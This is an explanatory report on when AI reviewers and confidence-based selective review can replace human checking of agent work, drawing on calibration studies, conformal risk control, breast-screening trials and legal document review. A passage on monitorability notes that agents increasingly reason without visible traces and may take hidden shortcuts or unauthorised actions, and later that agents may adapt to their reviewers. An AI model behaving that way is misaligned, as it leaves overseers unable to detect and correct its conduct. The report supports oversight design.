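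Changing the review method helps only if the new method makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. A program that recalculates totals is more likely to catch mistakes that AI judges miss, though it can't correct for wrong instructions.

### When reviewers can see less of the agent's reasoning

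Many models write out some of their reasoning before they act. An AI reviewer can use this text to find problems that the result doesn't show. If the shop's agent wrote that it couldn't find this month's discount codes and would load last month's instead, the reviewer could flag the mistake even if the agent left it out of its final report.

This source of information is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One reason, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible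 reasoning.

The finding is about monitoring what agents do, so it doesn't mean that AI reviewers are getting worse at checking finished code or figures. A reviewer can compare refunds with bank records, for example, without seeing the agent's reasoning. The change matters most for reviewers that look for hidden shortcuts or unauthorised actions, since these may leave little trace in the result. If such a reviewer finds nothing suspicious in the agent's reasoning, that is weaker evidence than it used to be that the agent behaved properly.

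A company can prepare for this by giving its reviewers records that the agent doesn't write, such as logs of the files it opened and the commands it ran. It should also remeasure the catch rate whenever it changes the agent's model, since a reviewer that worked well because the old agent explained itself could miss much more with the new one without anyone noticing.

### The case for AI review and for human samples

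AI review is much cheaper than human review. In the experiment with Claude and Codex, a review added $0.12 to $0.25 to the cost of each programming problem and took about 30 to 75 seconds. At $0.25 each, reviewing 10,000 outputs would cost $2,500, compared with $120,000 for human review at 12 minutes each. Longer documents would cost more to review, but AI review would still be much cheaper even at ten times the price.

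An AI reviewer can also check the last output of the day as carefully as the first, and it sometimes does far better than people. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, so human review isn't always safer.

Much of the cost comes from checking the outputs that the AI reviewer flags. If it catches 60% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs, it would flag about 665 of the 10,000 outputs. Checking each for 12 minutes would cost about $8,000, more than three times the cost of the AI reviews. The total of about $10,500 is less than a tenth of the cost of full human review with the same catch rate. This comparison holds only if the AI reviewer achieves that catch rate on the company's own work.

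To establish this, the company needs people to audit a random sample of the outputs that the AI reviewer accepted, because other AI systems may miss the same errors as the reviewer. Checking 300 outputs for half an hour each would cost $9,000 and bring the total to about $19,500.

People make mistakes too, including some that AI systems also make. But Kohli's measure of independence was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the nine models on the same questions, which suggests that people's errors overlap less. Human auditors who know what the work is for can also notice when the instructions left out something important.

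When several AI reviewers vote, it makes sense for people to check a sample that includes both unanimous and divided cases. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this to estimate how often the majority is wrong at each level of agreement. If unanimous approvals are wrong nearly as often as divided ones, the company shouldn't use agreement between its AI reviewers to decide which work can skip human review.

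## Sending only doubtful cases to people

Agreement between AI reviewers is one possible sign that a result is safe to accept. Another is the agent's confidence, which a company can measure by asking the agent how likely its answer is to be right. In *selective review*, the company accepts a result if the agent's confidence reaches a set threshold and sends the rest to a person.

### How reliable the combination is

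If people review a share *r* of the cases, the share that end up right is:

*R* = (1 − *r*) × accuracy of accepted cases + *r* × human success

*R* is the combined reliability of the agent and the people. Human success is the share of reviewed cases that are correct after a person has dealt with them.

Suppose an agent assigns 1,000 supplier invoices to accounts and gets 800 right. Of the 300 invoices it is least confident about, it gets only 165 right (55%), so it gets 635 of the other 700 right (90.7%). If people review the 300 and get 270 of them right (90%), the total rises to 905, and reliability goes from 80% to 90.5%.

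| Situation | Reliability |
|---|---|
| No review | 80% |
| People review the 300 least confident cases and succeed on 90% | 90.5% |
| The same, but confidence carries no information | 83% |
| The same as the second row, but people succeed on 80% | 87.5% |

In the third row, the 300 reviewed invoices are no harder than the rest, so the ones accepted without review are still only 80% right. Reviewers do just as much work but prevent far fewer errors.

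Human success of 90% is also a demanding assumption. The agent gets 55 of every 100 reviewed invoices right, so people would have to correct 35 of its 45 errors, or 78%, without introducing new ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught half that share of silent defects, 39%. At that rate, human success would be about 73% and reliability about 85%.

Ideally, a company would send a case to a person whenever the person is more likely than the agent to get it right, a rule that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. A confidence threshold is based only on how sure the agent is, but if a contract clause is ambiguous, the lawyer may be just as unsure. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore recommends ranking cases by whether a review can help, as well as by the chance of error, the harm an error would do and the cost of the review.

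### Confident errors

In the invoice example, 65 of the 95 remaining errors are in the accepted invoices, which nobody checks. The number of errors missed this way depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

An agent is *well calibrated* if it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, and similarly at other levels. Selective review instead requires the agent to give lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. A badly calibrated agent can do this perfectly, for example by giving 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. If an agent is right 80% of the time and always gives 80%, it is well calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help in choosing which cases to check.

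Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Coding agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
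| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The scores in the last column are close to the 50% that random confidence estimates would get, so sending people the cases where the models were least confident would have been little better than choosing cases at random. These tasks were unusually hard for the three models, which newer ones have since replaced.

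Confidence estimates made during the work were no more helpful. GPT's and Claude's estimates usually fell as the task went on, but they fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

The researchers also told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one task, an agent had added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance. Across all three models, 72% of failures got an estimate of 70% or more without this instruction, compared with 45% with it. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

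Correcting confidence with past results takes less work. If a company's records show that answers with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, it can treat 90% confidence as a 70% chance of being right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, and advises against treating it as a probability without such a correction. But lowering every estimate this way doesn't change their order, so a company that reviews the least confident 30% of cases would still review the same ones.

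Training can improve how well an agent's confidence ranks cases by their chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the final outcome of a task in a text-based household simulation. The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Before training, the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 49% of the time. After training, the figure was between 56% and 66%, depending on the reward.

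The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a second simulation showed some signs of improvement. A company that runs an agent twice on one invoice therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's confidence to choose between the two answers. Among the steps where the agent was most confident, higher confidence didn't reliably mean more success, so a threshold of 99% may be no safer than one of 95%.

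The signal can come from the record of the agent's run or from past cases instead of the agent's own estimate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate confidence from the whole run, and their method did better than existing ones on eight benchmarks. In the purchasing log that Pal and Bhattacharya studied, the share of past cases that took the most common next step predicted their simulated agent's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. This works only where there are enough past cases, and 12.5% of the decisions in the log were of a kind that occurred fewer than 1,000 times.

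### The READY study

Scale AI, an AI data company, tested selective review in its READY study (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *READY or Not*). Sixteen agent systems each answered 750 audit questions about patients' medical records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents could answer "yes", "no", or "indeterminate" if the data were missing or medically ambiguous, and they also stated their confidence.

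The researchers randomly split the cases, using 375 to choose each system's threshold and the other 375 to test it. A threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, so they aimed for reliability five percentage points above the target when choosing. A threshold passed the test only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the system's reliability reached the target. Across all the targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

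The table shows how much review some of the systems needed for a target of 76%. The "sorting" column gives the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

| System | Accuracy without review | Sorting | Review needed if people succeed on 90% | Review needed if people succeed on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 68% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 68% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
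| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 60% | 39.2% | 68.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 68% | 33.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 71% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 65% | Failed at 10.9% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, so it needed a stricter threshold.

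The two systems may be less alike than their accuracy figures suggest. Those figures come from the first half of the cases, and the researchers chose this pair because the scores were so close. The published results for the second half imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 75% of cases and GPT-5.4 on about 69%. The difference in how many cases they sent to people also varies with the target. For a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 sent 41.6% and GPT-5.4 sent 59.2%. For a target of 71%, both sent about 12%, and GPT-5.4 failed the test.

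The biggest weakness is that no person reviewed any of the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right, whichever cases an agent sent. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 55% of the cases it sent, as in the invoice example. To reach 90%, reviewers who started from its answers would again have to correct about 78% of its errors in those cases.

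The researchers repeated the analysis with a human success rate of 80%. Nine of the 16 systems could then meet the 76% target only by sending every case to a person. Across all 496 combinations of 16 systems and 31 targets, the average share of cases sent to a person rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and in 311 combinations every case went to a person. The highest target that any system met without sending every case to a person was 77.5%.

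They also calculated the lowest human success rate at which the original thresholds would still pass. It was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A company could usefully ask a supplier for this figure and compare it with its own reviewers' success rate.

A target of 76% still allows about a quarter of the audits to be wrong. To reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people, even with the more generous assumption about human success. No system could reach a target above 90%, because neither the people nor the accepted cases were right more than 90% of the time.

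Some systems also gave confidence scores that were too coarse, and a threshold can't separate cases with the same score. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different scores, so it had no suitable threshold short of full review. Qwen-3.7-Plus sorted its answers better than MiniMax-M3 but needed almost twice as much review, because the nearest threshold it could use gave an estimated reliability of 87.4%, far above the target.

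GLM-5.2 had the opposite problem. It sent only 10.9% of cases to people. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would not have raised the lower bound to the target, because they would have seen so few cases.

A much simpler rule did about as well as confidence alone. It sent a person every indeterminate answer, along with any yes or no answer below a confidence threshold. People reviewed 48.9% of cases on average under this rule, compared with 53.0% using confidence alone. Indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no answers. A company should check whether the type of answer, the supplier or the document format predicts errors before it relies on confidence.

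The results also depend on what counts as success. About 22% of the runs had a serious fault in how the agent reached its answer, even if the answer was right. Counting these runs as failures raised average review to 69.8%. At the 76% target, it also narrowed the gap between Sonnet 5 (41.6%) and GPT-5.4 (46.9%).

### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Selective prediction* is the study of systems that answer some cases and decline others. Answering fewer cases usually lowers the error rate among those answered. The aim is to find the threshold that lets the system answer the most cases while keeping that error rate within a limit.

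*Conformal risk control* is a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. It makes no assumption about how often or where the agent goes wrong. Kotte (2026) describes one version in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. The company collects past cases for which it knows the right answer and decides on the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted cases. It starts with the strictest threshold and calculates an upper bound on the error rate:

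upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of past cases that the threshold would accept, and δ is the risk the company will take that the guarantee fails. If the bound is within the limit, the company tries a slightly looser threshold. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the limit and uses the one before it. This rule prevents the company from trying hundreds of thresholds and picking one that met the limit by luck.

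With δ at 10% and 600 accepted cases, the second term is about five percentage points, so the company would need an observed error rate of 5% or less to guarantee a true rate of at most 10%. With 2,400 accepted cases, an observed rate of 7.5% would be enough. Kotte also tests tighter formulas that often need fewer cases.

No method can guarantee a low error rate if the agent is wrong too often and the company wants to accept nearly everything. If the agent's overall error rate is *μ* and the limit is *α*, the company must withhold at least this share of cases:

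(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

If an agent is wrong 20% of the time and the limit on errors among accepted cases is 5%, people have to review at least 0.15/0.95, or about 16%, of cases, even if the confidence scores sort them perfectly. In the invoice example, people review 30% of cases to bring the error rate among accepted ones down to 9.3%. By the same formula, 12% would be enough with perfect sorting.

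Kotte tried to get guarantees for 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. At the stricter limits, the best formula succeeded for only 80, mostly because the models were wrong far more often than the limits allowed. The models were open ones with up to 72 billion parameters, much weaker than today's leading systems.

The guarantee covers the error rate among accepted cases as a group. It doesn't cover any particular invoice or how well people handle the cases they receive.

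Researchers have also applied these methods to AI judges. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that a threshold picked by hand, even one tuned on test data, gives no formal guarantee. It names two earlier methods, Trust or Escalate (2025) and SCOPE (2026), which guarantee that the judgements they accept will agree with people's at least a set share of the time. An AI judge that misses an error still counts as correct if the people it is compared with missed it too.

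Agents that act through tools need more specific guarantees. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) warn that a guarantee for a whole action can hide failures in one dangerous part of it. Suppose an agent fills in 20 fields for each email, including the recipient. If it gets the recipient wrong 10% of the time and each of the other fields wrong 0.5% of the time, the error rate across all fields is just under 1%, but one email in ten goes to the wrong person. Their method sets a separate error limit for each kind of field. In tests with six language models, it stayed within these limits more consistently than the alternatives.

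*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) treats the agent's whole run as one case, because an error can start in a search or a tool call long before the final answer. It also raises an alarm when new runs no longer resemble earlier ones. It has not yet been tested on a company's real traffic.

### When the mix of cases changes

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the past ones. Suppose 100 of the 700 accepted invoices now come from a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout. The agent is as confident as before but gets only half of them right. Reliability falls from 90.5% to about 86.4%. People still receive 300 invoices and get 90% of them right, so they have no reason to suspect a problem.

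Kotte chose a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the model's error rate was above the limit. In 14 of 16 tests, the error rate among accepted cases also exceeded the limit. Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't help in those tests, but it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the cases changed gradually.

But to make such adjustments, the company must find out whether accepted answers were right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the usual situation, in which the system learns the right answer only for cases that go to a person. The company therefore still needs random audits of accepted cases to find the agent's confident errors.

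### Reviewers who receive only the hard cases

The formula treats the human success rate as fixed, but that rate may change when people review only doubtful cases. Those cases are likely to be harder for people too, so a success rate measured on ordinary work will probably be too high.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first applied three sorting methods to chest X-rays. One of the two diagnostic categories made up only about 3% of the training images. When the methods sent about 10% of all X-rays to people, they sent between 38% and 48% of those in the rare category.

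The researchers then asked 226 people without special training to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, while in the other groups 90% of the images were of one kind. People got 72% of the smooth images right when the mix was even, but 62% when most images were smooth. Accuracy on the images that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority. People may have expected more variety and begun to doubt their answers after a long run of the same one.

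The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and professional reviewers may be less affected by an unusual mix. Also, nobody told the participants what mix to expect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers, which would cost a company almost nothing.

Human success also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If human success on the invoices fell by the same 11 points, reliability would drop by 3.3 points. They propose a system that tracks each reviewer's recent accuracy and sends that reviewer fewer cases when it falls, but they tested it only with simulated reviewers.

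With a high threshold, people can also receive more cases than they have time to review. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the penalty for sending a case to a person rises with the length of the queue. Accepting more cases without review when reviewers are busy keeps work moving, but more errors go uncaught.

Before relying on selective review, a company should measure how often reviewers are right on the cases its threshold would send them, using independently established answers. It could also add some randomly chosen accepted cases to the reviewers' queue without marking them. This would make the queue more like the full set of cases and might reveal errors the AI made with high confidence, though nobody has yet tested whether it improves reviewers' accuracy.

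## What happened when human readers were removed: breast screening and legal documents

No person reviewed any cases in the READY study, so it couldn't show what happens when an organisation cuts human reading. Breast screening programmes and lawyers have cut it, and researchers have measured what they missed afterwards. In both fields, people search many cases for the few that matter. Standard screening in Sweden finds cancer in about five women in 1,000, and in one recent legal comparison about 7% of the documents were relevant. People can also discover misses later, because a missed cancer may cause symptoms before the next screening, and lawyers can check a random sample of the documents nobody read.

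### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a programme needs about 2,300 extra readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

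The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could decide which images need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, while two read those that scored 10 (7.2% of the total) and any the software failed to analyse. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening were in images with the top score.

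The AI also helped radiologists read the images. They could see the score, and if an image scored 8 or more, they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading it without the marks.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

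| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. But the trial mainly studied *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the clear screening. These are the closest thing in screening to escaped errors, although many are not reading mistakes. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20–30% show highly suspicious signs on the earlier image.

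The published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI procedure could have led to anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out in advance to rule out an increase of 20%, and they did so narrowly. The trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes no change, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the trial was not powered to show superiority. A radiologist in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women...* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the 12% reduction clinically relevant.

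The share of cancers found rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but these percentages count only cancers that came to light. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which brought the totals to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Chance may explain part of the gap, but many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for two years under standard reading. If the control group also had about 420 cancers, its radiologists found only 62% of them. Follow-up reveals only the errors that surface before it ends, so it can make a check seem better than it is. Some of the extra cancers may also never have caused harm, though the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours.

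MASAI can't show the effect of removing the second reader alone, because the remaining reader got AI help at the same time. By the estimate Lång and colleagues cite, screening 53,000 women with one reader and no AI would have missed about 23 cancers that a second reader would have found. The AI help evidently more than made up for this. A company that drops a second reviewer without giving the first one any new help shouldn't expect the same result.

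Radiologists also used their own judgement. The trial instructed them to call back women whose images were in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists called back only 38.9% of the 655 women the AI put in this group. Calling back all of them could have caused up to 400 more false alarms, increasing the trial's total by up to half.

The researchers also did a safety check after 80,000 women, comparing the AI group's detection rate with a preset minimum of three cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. The minimum was lenient, since standard reading found 5.1 per 1,000 and the AI group's rate could have been 40% lower than that and still passed.

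The 44% drop in readings saved a smaller share of radiologists' total working time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (2026), a Norwegian study, gives a reading time of 30 to 60 seconds, so the 48,444 readings that MASAI avoided would have taken roughly 400 to 800 hours. The study also found that halving the number of readings has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their time on other tasks.

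### Trials and rollouts elsewhere

At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI. But in a trial published in March 2026, which Allegretto reports on in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI procedure cleared about two-thirds of the images with no human reading, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so people could still find any cancer in an image that the AI had cleared. Researchers could therefore test removing human readers without exposing the women to the full risk.

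The AI procedure found about 15% more cancers, but about 15% more women were called back, an increase too large to meet the trial's limit. For every 10,000 women, about ten more cancers were found and 70 more women were called back. The AI cut reading by almost two-thirds, but some of the work moved to the follow-up tests.

An earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also compared different ways of reading the same women's images. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results counted as no worse than double reading. The review advises against averaging the results of these trials with MASAI's, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

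Other evidence comes from programmes that started using AI without randomly assigning women to it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German project that studied 461,818 women at 12 sites. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for Denmark's national programme.

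| Programme | How researchers compared | Change in human reading | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Women called back, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Random assignment | 44% fewer readings | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| March 2026 trial | Both procedures on the same women | 64% less work | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose when to use AI | None removed | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% |
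| Denmark | Observational | 34% less work | 8.2 and 7.0 | About a fifth fewer with AI |

PRAIM shows why the second column matters. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the images it had tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the others, so the AI group contained more of the easy images. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this imbalance. Before correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the reported gain depends on the correction being right.

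The German study is more useful for its data on the images that a programme might stop reading. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 images as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, called back 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. The software also raised an alert when a radiologist cleared an image that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists called back 541 women after these alerts and found 204 cancers. They therefore found about one cancer for every 95 callbacks among the images tagged normal, compared with more than one for every three after an alert.

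Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But the calculation used images that people had read, and it counts only the cancers they found. A radiologist who sees a "normal" tag may look less carefully. The median reading time for these images was 16 seconds, compared with 30 for images without a tag or an alert. In the control group, radiologists found cancer in 2.3 of every 10,000 images that the AI rated normal, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The difference is based on only 45 cancers, and the way radiologists chose their images may explain it, but it is what we would expect if the tag made them less careful.

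AI can also pick out cases for people to read again. In the UK study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), software picked out 1,345 cases that people had already read. Reading them again led to 55 callbacks and found 11 more cancers. At about a minute each, the extra readings would take around two hours for each additional cancer found.

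### Reading fewer legal documents

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests, known as *responsive* documents. A company may have millions of emails and files to search. In *technology-assisted review*, people label some documents as responsive or not, and software uses the labels to rank the rest by how likely they are to be responsive. People read from the top of the ranking until few of the documents they reach are responsive, then check a random sample of the unread ones to estimate how many responsive documents they missed.

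*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known comparison with full manual review. It analysed a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. In two teams that used software, people read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request. On average, these teams found 77% of the documents relevant to a request, and 85% of the documents they selected were relevant. Their results were better than those of the exercise's own human reviewers. However, Cormack belonged to one of the two teams. The teams could also appeal against the reviewers' judgements before a senior lawyer made the final decisions, and this may have favoured the teams.

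Language models can work from the instructions lawyers already write for human reviewers, without first learning from labelled examples. *Beyond the Bar* describes the first study of this in a live case, which used GPT-4. Courts have accepted the older kind of software for more than a decade, but Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) found no authority that had declared language models reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive.

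Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* summarises a comparison that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. A language model found 88% of the responsive documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. A team of 24 people using older ranking software found 64% and took 1,123 hours. The model also flagged many more irrelevant documents. Only 29% of the documents it selected were responsive, compared with 39% for the team.

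The team's own quality check had measured the share of relevant documents found as 100%. The check sampled only what the process had set aside, so it couldn't detect documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. A fresh random sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the headline compared two different things. The human team had the last word on every document its software selected, while nobody reviewed the language model's selection. They recalculated the share of responsive documents found with the same rule for both:

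| Who made the final decision | Older ranking software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software alone | 97.2% | 88% |

The older software had put 97.2% of the responsive documents in front of people, who then rejected about a third of them. But if the firm had handed over all 34,409 documents the team read, only about 9% would have been responsive.

If someone has to read the documents the model selects, the 18 hours also cover only part of the work. The model flagged about 10,000 documents, and reading them at the team's pace of one and a half to two minutes each would add 250 to 330 hours. In this case, the extra reading would have lowered the share found from 88% to 59.5%.

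All these figures were calculated by treating one expert's judgements as correct, but another expert might have judged the documents differently. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the team considered responsive, so the expert and the team may have understood the request differently. In an earlier case that Cormack and Grossman cite, a professional team and the original reviewers agreed on only about 16% of the documents that either group had marked responsive.

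The expert wasn't fully consistent either. When Redgrave's researchers showed him the model's reasoning on 151 documents, he changed his answer on ten and called another six borderline. Cameron points out that no second expert checked whether his changes were correct or he had merely found the reasoning persuasive. Nor did anyone test whether reading the model's reasoning could also change his mind about documents he had marked responsive. An auditor who sees an agent's explanation before judging its work could be similarly swayed.

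The comparison covers one famous lawsuit, which the model may have known more about than it would about an ordinary dispute. Cormack and Grossman have their own interest in the result because they developed a rival method. They report that their method matched the language model after training on 2,000 labelled documents, still far fewer than the team read.

Results were less dramatic in a related task, choosing research papers for a literature review. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared two human procedures with two runs of GPT-5.4. All four kept 42–45% of the papers and found 82–83% of the eligible ones. The researchers still advise against letting a model exclude papers by itself. Their figures count only eligible papers that someone had already picked out and read in full, so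 papers that everyone overlooked don't appear as misses.

### When these results apply to agent work

Radiologists in MASAI answered the same question about every image, but the company's 10,000 monthly outputs include code changes, contract summaries and invoices. A score that picks out risky invoices may be useless for contracts. The Redgrave comparison of legal documents has the same limit. As Cameron notes, its results are all yes-or-no labels, and none covers the summaries and chronologies that lawyers also ask AI to write. Sorting invoices into accounts is much closer to what these studies tested than writing a market analysis is.

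The cases also have to stay similar, and even mammograms vary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's system on new cases at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed adjusting. Agent work can change more abruptly, because a new model may make different errors from the old one on the same task. PRAIM shows that such a study is still possible when the software is updated, since the software's AI models changed three times while it ran. But the manufacturer monitored the system throughout, and radiologists still read every image.

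An updated AI reviewer may also improve only on errors that people already catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared the software used in MASAI with a later version. The share of screening-detected cancers that got the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found, the share was almost unchanged, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. A company that tests a new AI reviewer only on errors from its own review log could see a similar improvement and wrongly assume that the reviewer had become better at finding the errors people miss.

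Screening has follow-up that most agent work lacks, because cancer registries record later diagnoses whether or not anyone suspects a reading mistake. A customer who gets too small a refund may complain, but an omitted contract clause may never matter, or may matter only in a dispute years later. For such work, random audits have to replace follow-up. Audits also produce results sooner, which is important because models change quickly. MASAI's final results came out three years after the last woman joined the trial, while Epoch AI's two rounds of tests, a month apart, involved different versions of the leading models.

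An AI reviewer's low risk score for an agent's work is weaker evidence than a low score for a mammogram. Unlike tumours, agents may adapt to their reviewers and tests. An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, whereas the screening AI had no part in making the image it judged.

Another difference is that MASAI went from two trained readers to one for most images, while a company that stops reviewing an agent's routine work usually goes from one reader to none. MASAI also allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. The company's change is closer to the March 2026 trial, in which standard double reading continued alongside the AI. The company could copy that design by having the AI record which outputs it would clear, while people still review every output without seeing the AI's decisions, and then comparing the two sets of decisions.

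Some business processes come close to MASAI's conditions. A company where two people approve every supplier payment could randomly assign payments either to that procedure or to one in which a second person sees only the high-risk ones. Bank records and supplier statements would later reveal many of the wrong payments in both groups, including those that every reviewer had approved.

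## Cutting human review in stages, and when to restore it

MASAI measured the effect of less reading by running the old and new procedures side by side. A company that wants to cut review of its agents' work can get a similar comparison by making the change in stages. First, it measures what its current review misses. Then it runs the new policy without acting on the results. Next, it stops reviewing one group of outputs at a time, starting where errors do the least harm. Throughout, it audits a random sample, and it restores full review if the results cross limits set in advance.

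### Measuring the baseline

The company needs to know how often its agents make serious errors, what share of those errors reviewers catch, and how many hours review takes. In the running example, agents make 300 serious errors in 10,000 monthly outputs, and reviewers take 2,000 hours to check the outputs and catch 60% of the errors. The error count and the catch rate have to come from an audit or planted errors.

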